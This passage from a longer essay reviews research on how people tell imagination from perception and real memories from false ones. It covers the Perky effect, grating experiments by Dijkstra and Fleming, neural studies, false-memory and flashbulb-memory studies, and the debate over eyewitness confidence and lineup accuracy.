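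The two theories agree on the facts in the second column but give different verdicts in every row. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, observes that theories like Goldman's explain well why justified beliefs are likely to be true but have trouble with the demon's victim, and that some philosophers now consider whether there is more than one kind of justification. If so, Jill could be reasonable from her own perspective even if her belief is no good as a guide to Jack's mood. This would end much of the dispute, but she would still want to know which kind of justification she should care about. If she is deciding whether to apologise to Jack, she presumably cares whether he is angry.

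Some disagreements are about facts instead. Siegel assumes for the sake of argument that beliefs can change how a face looks. Her opponents could say that Jill sees a neutral face and merely judges it to be angry, or that her fear directs her attention to his frown. Experiments could help decide between these descriptions, and the answer bears on how often real people are in Jill's position. Two people who accept phenomenal conservatism might also disagree about how far Sacks should have trusted a vivid scene from when he was seven, because they disagree about how often such scenes are accurate.

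## Telling imagery from perception in the laboratory

To test how well people tell imagery from perception, psychologists control what appears in front of them, ask them to imagine something at the same time, and count how often they mistake one for the other. These experiments bear on Hume's suggestion that people tell impressions from ideas by their vividness.

### The Perky effect

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a spot on a wall and imagine objects there. Without telling them, she projected faint pictures of the same objects onto the spot. Dijkstra and Fleming recount in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) that none of her subjects noticed the pictures. They thought they were looking at their own mental images, and made remarks such as "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

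Sacks took a fabricated memory for a real one. Perky's subjects made the opposite mistake and thought they had imagined pictures that were real. Hume accepted that people can mistake faint impressions for ideas, but the remark suggests that faintness does not fully explain the mistake. The pictures looked real enough, but her subjects dismissed them because they knew they had been trying to imagine those very things.

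Later researchers had mixed success repeating the result. Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, reviews the work of Sydney Segal, who named the Perky effect. Segal showed a faint stimulus on a random half of her trials, and compared blocks in which people imagined objects with blocks in which they tried not to imagine anything. In one experiment, imagining lowered their sensitivity, d′, from 2.74 to 1.70. For an unbiased observer, that would lower accuracy from about 91% to about 80%. Their criterion for reporting a stimulus hardly changed.

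Segal's experiments answer a slightly different question from Perky's. They show that imagining makes a real stimulus harder to detect, which could happen even if people never confused the two. Reeves notes that images nobody could mistake for the stimulus can also make it harder to see. He doubts that distraction is the main reason, because the effect lasts four or five seconds after people clear the image from their minds and disappears if they imagine the object behind the stimulus instead of on top of it.

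Other researchers found that imagery made a stimulus easier to detect. To explain both findings, Reeves proposes that a matching image always boosts the signal from the stimulus, but that every image also adds noise, which grows with the signal. Imagery therefore helps people detect a faint stimulus, where the boost matters more, but hinders them with a stronger one, where the noise matters more. In his own experiment, the point at which imagery began to hinder detection depended on the strength of the signal, not on how vivid people's images were.

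Running many trials with the same person may also have changed the results. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) reports that once people know what an experiment is testing, they tend to change their answers to what they think is correct. Also, anyone who discovers that real pictures sometimes appear will start to look for them. Dijkstra and Fleming think this could explain why reports of the Perky effect declined over the century and eventually reversed, as experiments with many trials became normal.

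### One critical trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming avoided the problem by giving each person only one critical trial. Online participants watched flickering visual noise and imagined a grating, a patch of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. After each trial they rated how vivid the image had been, from 1 (not vivid at all) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing). On the tenth trial, without warning, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. Its tilt matched the imagined one for some people and was at right angles to it for the others. Participants rated the vividness of their image as usual, and the researchers then asked whether there had been a grating on the screen, or only noise and whatever they had imagined.

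Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models of how people might answer. X is the strength of the signal from the screen and V is the strength of the mental image, each measured separately for the two tilts. I is the vividness a person reports, and α is the weight given to X. In every model, a person says "real" if a quantity P is above a fixed threshold.

Separate sources: P = X, I = V

Suppression: P = αX − V, I = V

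Mixing: P = I = V + αX

If the sources are separate, it should make no difference whether the grating matches the image, and people who say "real" should report the same vividness as people who say "imagined". The suppression model, which follows Perky, assumes that the brain discounts any signal that agrees with what the person intends to imagine. A matching grating should then seem real less often, and the people who dismiss it should have the most vivid images. If the brain adds the two signals together, a matching grating should seem real more often, and people who call it real should report more vivid imagery, because the grating has added to it.

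The results fitted the mixing model. Of the 146 people who saw a matching grating, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% of the 126 who saw one at right angles to their image. Among those who saw a matching grating, average vividness was 3.12 for people who said "real" and 2.16 for people who said "imagined". The difference in the other group was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Most people shown a matching grating (59%) still said there had been only noise. That resembles what happened to Perky's subjects, though some of these people may not have seen any grating, real or imagined. Dijkstra and Fleming also excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. For people shown the non-matching grating, the wrong tilt was the one they were imagining, so these exclusions may have removed some people who took imagination for reality. The 25% is therefore best read as the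 share who detected the real grating, not the share who thought they saw something.

Another possible objection is that people who noticed the real grating rated its vividness instead of their own image's. To rule this out, Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed no grating. About 12% said there had been one, and they rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than did the people who correctly said there had not (2.80 against 2.29).

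Participants had also rated their images on the earlier trials, when the screen showed only noise. These ratings provide another way to compare people who were right to say "real" with people who were wrong.

| Last trial | Judgement | Average vividness on earlier trials | Average vividness on last trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching grating | "Real" (correct) | 2.11 | 3.12 |
| Matching grating | "Imagined" (wrong) | 2.48 | 2.16 |
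| No grating | "Real" (wrong) | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| No grating | "Imagined" (correct) | 2.24 | 2.29 |

People who correctly said "real" had rather weak images until the last trial, when their ratings jumped by a full point. Those who wrongly said "real" had vivid images throughout, with no change on the last trial. A sudden rise above a person's usual level therefore looks like a better sign of a real grating than a high level does. These are group averages from two separate samples, so we can't tell from them how well such a rise would sort individual cases.

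The ratings also fit poorly with the simplest version of the mixing model. If everyone had the same threshold, people with more vivid imagery should have called a matching grating real more often. But those who called it real had weaker images on the earlier trials, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that cleanly separates reality from imagination. People may set their thresholds based partly on what their own imagination is usually like.

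Absolute vividness was a very weak guide to whether a grating was there. When the rows of the table are combined, average vividness on the last trial was about 2.55 with a matching grating and 2.35 with none. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. Vividness was more closely related to people's answers. Among those with a matching grating, it separated "real" answers from "imagined" ones with an AUROC of about 0.71. The experimenters had deliberately made the grating hard to see, and vividness would presumably do much better with ordinary objects in good light.

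### Why strong imagery misleads

Dijkstra and Fleming think that people rarely confuse images with perceptions, even if the two differ mainly in strength, because images are usually much weaker. When someone imagines a scene, no signal arrives from the eyes, and certain neurons in the first visual area of the cortex stay inactive. The resulting signal is weaker and less precise, so it seldom reaches the threshold.

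But this protection lasts only while the images stay weak. Suppose images have an average strength of 0 and perceptions an average of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a person takes anything above 1.5 to be real. She will misjudge about 7% of each. If her images become one unit stronger, about 31% of them will seem real. Raising her threshold to 2.5 would bring this back down to 7%, but she would then dismiss 31% of her perceptions as imaginary. If her images became as strong as her perceptions, no threshold would do better than guessing.

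*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) describes a more general version of this limit. In machine learning, engineers sometimes train two networks against each other: a generator that produces fake data and a discriminator that tries to tell it from real data. Once the fake data has exactly the same statistical pattern as the real data, even the best possible discriminator can only guess. In what he calls a speculative discussion, Gershman suggests that the brain contains something similar and that people experience as real whatever their discriminator accepts. The limit applies to any cue the discriminator might use, so replacing strength with a subtler mark would help only if imagination failed to reproduce that mark, which is much the same argument the Academics made against the Stoics.

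The threshold could also explain Perky's result. In 1910 her subjects had little reason to suspect a hidden projector, and Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that they may have needed an unusually strong signal before they would call anything real. A high threshold could be sensible in that situation. In the example above, if only one in ten of the person's experiences were perceptions, she would make the fewest mistakes with a threshold of about 2.2 instead of 1.5, although she would then miss about 22% of the perceptions. Dijkstra and Fleming also suggest that Perky's finding may have been a chance result, since she tested few people, or that her subjects may have experienced the pictures as real but concluded that they were imaginary because they could think of no other explanation.

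### Confidence moves with the bias

A person who mistakes a mental image for a perception might still feel unsure, and could notice the mistake from her own low confidence. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, found in three experiments that people report a faint grating more readily while imagining the same one. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, then tested whether people allow for this effect when rating their confidence. They analysed data from 102 people in a first experiment and 111 in a second. In each block of trials, people looked for a grating with a particular tilt while imagining the same grating, one at right angles to it, or nothing. A real grating appeared on half of the trials. After each answer, people rated their confidence on a slider from "complete guess" to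 "absolutely certain".

Imagining the same grating made people more willing to say they had seen one. Their criterion, c, fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, with no reliable change in d′. The effect was modest. A rough calculation from the second experiment's averages suggests that people reported a grating on about 11% of blank trials without imagery and about 14% with it. Imagining the other grating did not reliably change the criterion, but it made people somewhat less accurate in the second experiment.

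A lower criterion has two possible explanations. People may have demanded less evidence before saying "yes", or the imagined grating may have added the same amount of evidence on every trial, whether or not a real one was there. The yes-or-no answers look the same either way, which is one reason the researchers also collected confidence ratings. Someone who knows that imagining a grating makes her say "yes" too easily should, while imagining one, be less confident in her "yes" answers and more confident in her "no" answers. If the imagined grating looks to her like part of the evidence, both effects should reverse.

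On the usual statistical tests, confidence did not change significantly in the first experiment, but in the second, people were slightly more confident in their "yes" answers while imagining the same grating. The researchers then fitted a model to estimate how far the evidence had to be from the point where people switched between "yes" and "no" for them to be highly confident in each answer. In a simulation based on the first experiment, these two distances differed by about 0.4 for simulated people who fully allowed for the effect of imagery. The estimated differences were −0.07 in the first experiment (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15). The first result is hard to reconcile with people fully allowing for imagery, but they may have allowed for it slightly.

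Confidence still gave people some information about which of their answers were right, although the paper's title could suggest that it was useless. The researchers also measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, compared with what each person's accuracy would allow. A score of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. People scored between about 0.5 and 0.6 on average, and imagery made no significant difference. But confidence did not correct for the signal that imagery added. It resembles the gossip that Jill counted as a second source, because the image that produced the "yes" also produced the confidence in it.

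At the end of the second experiment, people rated how imagery had affected them, on a scale from 0 (much less likely to report a grating) to 100 (much more likely). The average rating for imagining the same grating was 68, so most people had a fair idea of the direction of the effect. But people who thought the effect was large did not reliably show a large one, and their ratings were unrelated to their confidence on individual trials. They may have worked out afterwards what imagery was likely to do, without noticing its effect at the time.

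Hume thought that a person could correct for vividness by reflecting on what had caused it. These participants had the general knowledge to do this, but apparently did not apply it on each trial. The wording of the question may have contributed, because Dijkstra and colleagues asked whether there was a grating on the screen, which people could take as a question about what they saw or what they believed. The researchers cite an experiment on a visual illusion in which people answered the two questions separately. People allowed for the illusion when they said what was really there, but not when they said how it looked. Lucid dreamers can likewise know that something is unreal while it still looks real, as can people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have hallucinations after losing some of their sight.

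### Signals in the brain

If people judge reality by the strength of a mixed signal, the brain should register strength similarly for images and perceptions. Dijkstra and Fleming looked for evidence of this in existing brain scans of 35 people, who had rated the vividness of their mental images in one task and the visibility of briefly flashed pictures in another. Both ratings were associated with activity in the same three areas, two in the frontal lobes and one in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath them. A computer program trained on scans from one task to tell strong from weak experiences was right 52% or 53% of the time on the other task, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence for a shared code, though the scans detected only a slight overlap.

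In 2025, Dijkstra and colleagues tested the model more directly in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. People lay in a scanner and imagined a tilted grating while looking at visual noise, which contained a real grating half of the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, an area that helps people recognise objects, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. Fluctuations in this activity predicted on which trials people would confuse the two. Activity in a network of frontal areas tracked the final answer. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers think that the anterior insula compares the fusiform signal with a threshold to determine whether the experience counts as real.

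Strong activity in the fusiform gyrus accompanied the answer "real" even when that answer was wrong, so a scientist using that activity to tell whether a grating was on the screen would tend to make the same mistakes as the person in the scanner. The study shows only a correlation between the activity and the judgements. To test whether one causes the other, researchers would have to stimulate the area and see whether things then seem more real, which Dijkstra says her group plans to do.

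Scans average the activity of many thousands of neurons, so imagery and perception could look alike in a scan while using different neurons that lie close together. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* (2026), Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from single neurons in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes for medical reasons. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures followed what the researchers call an axis code. Each neuron has its own direction in a space of visual features, and it fires more the further an object lies in that direction. For instance, a neuron might fire more the rounder an object is. The researchers could reconstruct the object a person was looking at from the activity of many such neurons.

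When the patients imagined objects they had seen earlier, about 40% of these neurons became active again and followed the same code. Wadia told Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that these neurons responded to seen and imagined objects "with roughly equal strength". This could still fit the idea that images are weaker than perceptions. If many of the other neurons stayed quiet during imagery, the signal from the whole population would have been weaker.

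A computer program could also tell from a small number of these neurons whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object. In their commentary *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) conclude that this part of the brain contains enough information to distinguish the two, but say it is unclear what the program relied on. The patients closed their eyes to imagine, so it may have detected an effect of having their eyes shut. Even if it found a real difference between imagery and perception, the patients' brains may not use it. Frede's Stoics needed an unnoticed difference of this kind, but it would have to remain when people make mistakes.

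### Why imagination reuses perception

A brain that kept imagination and perception in separate systems would never have to tell them apart by strength. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that this separation would have a serious drawback, starting from what imagination is for. Before buying a couch, someone may imagine turning it different ways to see whether it will fit through her front door. This helps only if the imagined couch behaves as a real one would, so her imagination has to draw on everything she has learned from seeing and moving objects. She must also not come to believe that the couch is already in the house.

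They consider three ways to build a mind that can do this. It could have a second copy of its perceptual system, with everything that system has learned, and use the copy only for imagining. That would work, but it would waste a lot of the brain. It could instead copy only the scene it needs for a particular simulation. But a copied scene does not include the knowledge of what would happen next, just as a photograph of a video game doesn't show how the game continues. Or it could run the simulation on the perceptual system itself. Imagination can then use everything perception has learned, but the same activity can now mean either that something is there or that the mind is imagining it.

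This explains why better imagination may bring a greater risk of error. The more closely a simulation follows what perception would do, the more useful it is for prediction, and the less it differs from perception. But the argument assumes that the brain's design is efficient, and evolution does not always find the most efficient design. Recordings from single neurons are better evidence that human brains reuse the system, at least in part.

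Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea then suggest that a shared system might tell imagination from perception because imagination leaves out sensory detail. To find out whether a couch will fit, a person needs to imagine its shape but not its colour, so a brain that only imagined shapes could treat colour as a sign of reality. But some tasks require detail. Someone who fell ill after a meal may need to imagine quite precisely how another dish would taste to judge whether it is similar enough to avoid. People also imagine details they don't need, such as the colour of the couch. Richness therefore makes it more likely that an experience is real, but does not prove it.

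A sense of control is the other main candidate. People can usually summon an image and change it at will, which they can't do with a real couch, so Reeves prefers to speak of the overall "strength" of an experience, meaning some combination of how vivid, how plausible and how *un*controllable it is. But images sometimes come to mind uninvited, and people don't usually mistake them for real objects. Perception also involves control, because people decide what to pay attention to. A sense of control can also mislead people, as it did when Perky's subjects tried to imagine the very objects she was projecting and what they saw matched their intentions even though it came from the wall.

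The 2023 experiment counts against the idea that the brain simply subtracts whatever a person means to imagine, since matching gratings seemed real more often, not less. Dijkstra and Fleming think subtraction may be more important for actions. When someone speaks or moves her eyes, the resulting sounds and visual shifts are as strong as those from outside, so strength alone could not identify them as her own. Mental images are usually weak, so they may need subtraction less. Even with speech, intending to produce the words does not always stop people from mistaking them for an outside voice. Scientific American describes a 2016 study in which healthy people listened for sentences in noise while deliberately saying the same words silently to themselves. Those who were more prone to hallucinations more often reported a voice, whether or not there was one.

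In an earlier review, Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming concluded that no single factor marks an experience unambiguously as real or imagined. The 2026 paper proposes that the brain weighs several factors together and adjusts their weights to suit the task, perhaps with the help of the frontal areas that people use to judge their own performance. This is more of a research programme than a theory, because it does not yet specify how much weight each factor gets. The experiments with gratings reveal little about these weights, because a faint set of stripes is about equally plausible whether or not it is there.

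Plausibility probably matters a lot outside the laboratory. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly is still unlikely to think it is real, because she knows there are no pink elephants. Dijkstra's group is now studying the effect of context. But when people imagine something they have good reason to expect, this kind of knowledge makes the mistake harder to catch. Someone waiting for a visitor may keep thinking she hears a knock at the door, and the more likely the visit is, the less reason she has to doubt what she hears.

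## Vivid memories and confident eyewitnesses

Someone who thinks she hears a knock can open the door and look. If she wonders a week later whether there was a knock, she can rely only on her memory. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for judging whether a memory came from perception or from one's own mind. It is part of source monitoring, which also includes telling one outside source from another. Sacks failed at both when he pictured a scene while reading his brother's letter and later remembered it as one he had watched.

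### How people judge where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued in *Reality Monitoring* (1981) that people infer where a memory came from by comparing its features with those typical of memories from each source. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail, such as colours and sounds, and more about the time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. A woman who remembers how loud the knock was and which chair she was sitting in will probably conclude that she heard it. She can also draw on other knowledge, such as whether anyone was due to visit.

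The amount of detail in a memory is only a rough guide to whether the event happened, because people remember some real events vaguely and some imagined ones in detail. In a 1988 study by Johnson and colleagues, people reported more sensory detail and a clearer setting for events they had experienced than for events they had imagined. The difference was smaller for events from childhood, which may be one reason people mistake other people's stories for their own early memories.

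People do not always use the information they have about where a memory came from. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then had them read a description that mentioned objects the picture did not contain. When asked whether they had seen each object, people often said yes to ones they had only read about. When they had to choose between having seen it, having read about it, or both, the effect disappeared. The objects were familiar in both cases, but only the second question made people check where the familiarity came from.

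### Word lists and repeated imagining

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read people lists of words that were all associated with a word missing from the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". In their first experiment, people wrote down the missing word 40% of the time when they tried to recall a list. On a later recognition test, they were sure they had heard 75% of the words from the lists, 58% of the missing words and almost none of the unrelated new words.

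Confidence therefore separated the words people had heard from unrelated words almost perfectly, but hardly separated them from the associates missing from the list. When the alternative was a missing associate, being sure multiplied the odds that a word had been on the list by only about 1.3. How well confidence identifies real memories depends on which false items people have to reject, and Roediger and McDermott chose items that were hard to reject.

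Their second experiment asked whether people remembered hearing each word, perhaps recalling what they had thought at the time, or just knew it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, people said they remembered hearing 57% of the real words and 58% of the missing ones. But this yes-or-no judgment may miss smaller differences. When Mara Mather, Linda Henkel and Johnson asked for more specific ratings in 1997, people reported less detail about the sound of the missing words than of the real ones.

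Imagining an event several times can also make it seem real. In 1979, Johnson, Raye and colleagues showed people some pictures more often than others, and varied how often they asked people to imagine each one. The more often people had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, and the effect was larger in people with good visual imagery. Goff and Roediger (1998) found that the more times people imagined a simple action, such as breaking a toothpick, the more likely they were to say later that they had performed it. Hume's liars, who came to remember what they had often repeated, presumably went through the same process.

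Evidence about childhood events is less clear. Maryanne Garry and colleagues (1996) asked people how likely it was that various things had happened to them as children, and two weeks later had them imagine some of these things. Of those who imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who did not imagine it. Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy replied that people who first give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one the next time, even without imagining the event. Garry and colleagues also did not know who had really broken a window, whereas Goff and Roediger knew which actions each person had performed.

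### Flashbulb memories

Many people have vivid memories of how they heard shocking news. Roger Brown and James Kulik named these flashbulb memories in 1977. Checking their accuracy requires a record from the time. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch collected one by asking students how they had heard about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger the morning after it happened in January 1986. They put the same questions to 44 of the students in the autumn of 1988 and described the results in *Phantom Flashbulbs* (1992).

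Neisser and Harsch scored how well the two accounts matched on features such as where the student had been and who had told her. The average score was 2.95 out of 7. A quarter of the students scored 0 and only three scored 7, yet average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. One student first wrote that she had heard the news in a religion class, but later remembered seeing it on television with her roommate. Showing students their original accounts did not bring back the memories they had described.

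These scores measure consistency, and a consistent account can still be wrong. But an account written within a day is probably much closer to the truth than one written over two years later. Some of the later memories may also have been partly grounded. People usually hear shocking news several times, so a student might accurately remember watching the television coverage but wrongly think that this was how she found out.

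Neisser and Harsch had no ordinary memories for comparison, so their study can't show whether flashbulb memories are worse than others. Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin (2003) made that comparison in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*. On 12 September 2001, 54 students described how they had heard about the previous day's attacks and described an ordinary event from the days before. A third of them described both again after one week, a third after six weeks and the rest after 32 weeks. The two kinds of memory became less consistent at about the same rate. Ratings of vividness and of belief in the memory's accuracy fell for the ordinary event but stayed high for the attacks.

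After 32 weeks, a student could not use vividness to compare the accuracy of the two memories. Her memory of the attacks would seem much more trustworthy than her memory of a party, although it had changed about as much. To correct for this, as Hume's reflective person corrects for the effect of a fever, the students would have had to know that memories of shocking news stay vivid even as they become less accurate.

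### What makes people confident in a memory

Windsor, Dering and Donaldson (2026), in *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, compared how strongly confidence depends on the experience of remembering with how strongly it depends on being right. They showed students 160 photographs of natural scenes for two seconds each. Two minutes after the last one, the students saw pairs of photographs and had six seconds to choose the one they had seen before. The students rated how vividly they remembered it and how confident they were, both from 0 to 100, and then said whether they had had the experience of remembering it. The analysis covered 64 students and 2,194 choices, of which 62% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

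Students' average confidence was 62.9 when they said they remembered the photograph and 28.2 when they did not. It was 50.2 when they were right and 41.3 when they were wrong. Whether they said they remembered explained 32.8% of the variance in confidence, while whether they were right explained 2.1%. A rough calculation from these averages gives an AUROC of about 0.58 for using confidence to separate right choices from wrong ones.

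The comparison between 32.8% and 2.1% is not quite fair, because many right answers must have been lucky guesses. If students knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest, they would be right 62% of the time. Being right would then explain only about 19% of the variance in their confidence, even if confidence separated knowledge from guesswork perfectly. Reports of remembering have no such limit, though 2.1% is still poor compared with 19%. Students also gave these reports just after rating their confidence, so a high rating may have made them readier to say that they remembered.

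Vividness explained 67% of the variance in confidence. Some of this may be because the students gave the two ratings one right after the other on similar sliders. The vividness slider also started at 50 for the first half of the experiment, and many students left it there.

Windsor and colleagues chose some of the new photographs to mislead the students, following a design by the psychologist Endel Tulving. A third of the new photographs resembled the old one beside them, a third resembled a different photograph that the students had studied, and a third resembled nothing they had studied. Students were most confident (48.7) and least accurate (59%) when the new photograph resembled a different one they had studied. When it resembled the old one beside it, confidence was 44.6 and accuracy 63%, though this difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. A student who sees a new picture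 of a lake may remember studying a different lake, take that memory as evidence that she has seen this one, and choose the wrong picture.

The misleading photographs do not fully explain why confidence predicted accuracy so poorly. Even when the new photograph resembled nothing the students had studied, they were right only 65% of the time, and their confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy. The task itself was probably hard, since the photographs showed many similar flowers and mountains.

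Overall, students were still more accurate when they were more confident. When they rated their confidence at 76 or more, 78% of their choices were right, compared with 57% when they rated it at 50 or less. Across the whole experiment, whether students said they remembered the photograph made no significant difference to accuracy at a given level of confidence. But when the two photographs looked alike, highly confident students were right 80% of the time if they said they remembered the old one and 58% of the time if they did not.

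In a second study, people saw a cross somewhere on a circle before each photograph. When tested, they saw the photograph again, rated how vividly they remembered it, marked where the cross had been and rated their confidence in that location. Across 5,040 trials, vividness correlated at 0.74 with confidence but only 0.39 with accuracy. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.48, which is about 23% of the variance and ten times the figure from the first study. The tasks were different, but part of the improvement probably comes from measuring how close each answer was, which leaves less room for luck. The average error was about 22 degrees among the most confident quarter of answers, compared with 83 among the least confident and 90 expected from guessing.

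The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.78 when Windsor and colleagues averaged each person's answers before comparing people, but 0.42 when they calculated it separately for each person and averaged the results. The higher figure means that people with better memories are also more confident. The lower figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular memory, because it measures how well a person's confidence separates her accurate memories from her inaccurate ones.

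### A first lineup

Eyewitness research provides the best evidence in favour of confidence. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when police test a witness's memory properly and for the first time, highly confident identifications of a suspect are usually 95 to 100% correct. They call the proper conditions pristine:

- The lineup has one suspect and at least five fillers, people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. No one in the lineup stands out, so a witness who picks at random will usually land on a filler.
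- The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect, so he can't give hints.
- He tells the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- He records her confidence as soon as she chooses, before anyone comments on the choice.

The 95% figure covers only choices of the suspect. If a witness picks a filler, the police know she is wrong and will not charge anyone because of it. Leaving out filler choices makes sense for a court, which mainly wants to know how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty, but it also excludes most of the witnesses' mistakes from the calculation of how accurate confident witnesses are.

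A 2025 experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, in which 6,230 people watched a mock crime online, shows how much this matters. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) reports the number of choices at each confidence level. About 56% of the lineups contained the culprit. The others had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted one in six choices from those lineups as a choice of an innocent suspect. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

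| Confidence | Choices of any face | Share that were the culprit | Choices of a suspect | Share that were the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–60) | 1,676 | 35% | 709 | 83% |
| Medium (70–80) | 986 | 56% | 602 | 92% |
| High (90–100) | 1,148 | 81% | 956 | 98% |

The last column supports the claim that high-confidence suspect identifications are very accurate. (If half of the lineups contained the culprit, the highest figure would be about 97%.) The third column is a better test of confidence as an inner signal, because it includes every face that seemed familiar enough to choose. There, nearly a fifth of the most confident choices were wrong. Confidence was still very informative, since confident choices were right more than twice as often as hesitant ones.

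People who watch a mock crime know that nobody will go to prison if they are wrong. For evidence about real witnesses, Wixted and Mickes rely on 348 lineups that the Houston police ran during robbery investigations. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the researchers used a model based on signal detection theory to estimate how many were. Roughly, the model uses how often witnesses pick fillers, who are known to be innocent, to estimate how often they would pick an innocent suspect. If they pick suspects more often than that, the excess must come from guilty ones. The researchers estimated that 35% of the suspects were guilty and that, at that rate, about 95% of high-confidence suspect identifications would be correct. If half of the suspects had been guilty, the figure would have been about 97%.

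This reasoning fails if innocent suspects look more like the culprit than the fillers do, which could happen if police choose suspects for their resemblance to a published photograph. Critics suggested that this had happened in Houston. Wixted and Mickes reply that 48 people who knew only the witnesses' descriptions picked out the suspects no better than chance. They also fitted a version of the model that allowed for such bias and found none. When they fitted the original model to the online experiment without using the record of which lineups contained the culprit, its estimates of the share that did were 45% and 60%, fairly close to the true 50% and 61%.

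### How confidence rises later

In 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently told a court that Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells point out that she had been much less sure at first. When police showed her the photographs, she hesitated for almost five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy." The police then told her she had done well, and she grew more and more confident before the trial.

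Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield studied this effect in 1998 by showing people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. Everyone chose an innocent man. The experimenter told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Compared with the others, these people later remembered being more certain when they chose and having a better view of the gunman. The feedback had altered both their confidence and the evidence a jury might use to check it.

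After an officer gives a witness feedback, her confidence partly reflects what the police believe. If a jury counts that confidence as separate support for the police's case, it makes the same mistake as Jill, who took her own gossip as confirmation when Jack repeated it to her. The witness's honesty does not prevent this mistake, because she may not know how much of her confidence came from the officer.

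By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them. In a set of these cases that the law professor Brandon Garrett examined, every witness who had identified the wrong person was confident at trial. This shows that confident witnesses can be wrong, but not how often, because the cases are all wrongful convictions. For example, 250 confident mistakes would be 25% of 1,000 confident identifications but only 2.5% of 10,000. DNA tests can also reveal a mistake only if the culprit left biological evidence that still exists.

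Wixted and Wells believe that most of the witnesses in these cases began with low confidence, as Thompson did, and that courts could have avoided many of the convictions by taking that into account. In a 2022 article, *Convicting with Confidence?*, Shari Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues accept that a witness's initial confidence can be useful, but argue that the records from these cases are too incomplete to support such a strong claim. They also object to treating initial confidence as more important than everything else in a case. Wixted and Mickes reply that they do not hold that view, and that courts should also consider how quickly a witness decided and how she explained her choice.

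Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan urged caution in a 2017 commentary published with Wixted and Wells's review. One difficulty is that most real cases do not meet all the conditions, as Wixted and Mickes concede. A witness may already have seen the suspect's photograph online before the first lineup. Initial low confidence is easier to use. Wixted and Wells argue that it signals a high risk of error however the police ran the lineup, even if the witness had a long, clear view.

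American courts have often gone further than these critics. New Jersey, for example, tells jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy, and the American Psychological Association has cited research that put the correlation between them at 0.29 or less. But confident witnesses can be very accurate even when the correlation is low. Suppose witnesses are highly confident in 200 of 1,000 suspect identifications, and 97% of those are right, compared with 80% of the rest. The correlation between high confidence and accuracy is then only about 0.18, because most of the less confident witnesses are right too. A juror who ignored confidence because of the low correlation would miss that the less confident identifications were wrong more than six times as often as the highly confident ones.

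### Poor views and young witnesses

Wixted and Wells expected high confidence to remain a good sign of accuracy even when the witness had a poor view. Carolyn Semmler and colleagues theorise that witnesses who realise they did not see the culprit well may require a face to match their memory more closely before they say they are sure. Confident identifications would then become rarer but stay accurate.

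The online experiment mostly fits this theory. As the simulated distance to the culprit grew from 10 to 210 feet, the share of people who confidently identified a suspect fell from 33% to less than 3%. The accuracy of these suspect identifications stayed high until the longest distance, where it was 89%. However, almost half of the confident choices at that distance were fillers. People became more cautious as the distance grew, but not enough to keep their choices as accurate as they were up close.

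In another experiment, by Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020), only 63% of high-confidence suspect identifications were correct when people had seen the culprit from 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes give this result little weight, because it rests on about 19 identifications and a few careless participants could have produced it. But about seven of those 19 were identifications of innocent suspects. Wixted and Mickes estimated that number by counting the confident choices of fillers from lineups without the culprit and dividing by six. The seven therefore represent around 40 confident choices, which are harder to attribute to a few careless participants.

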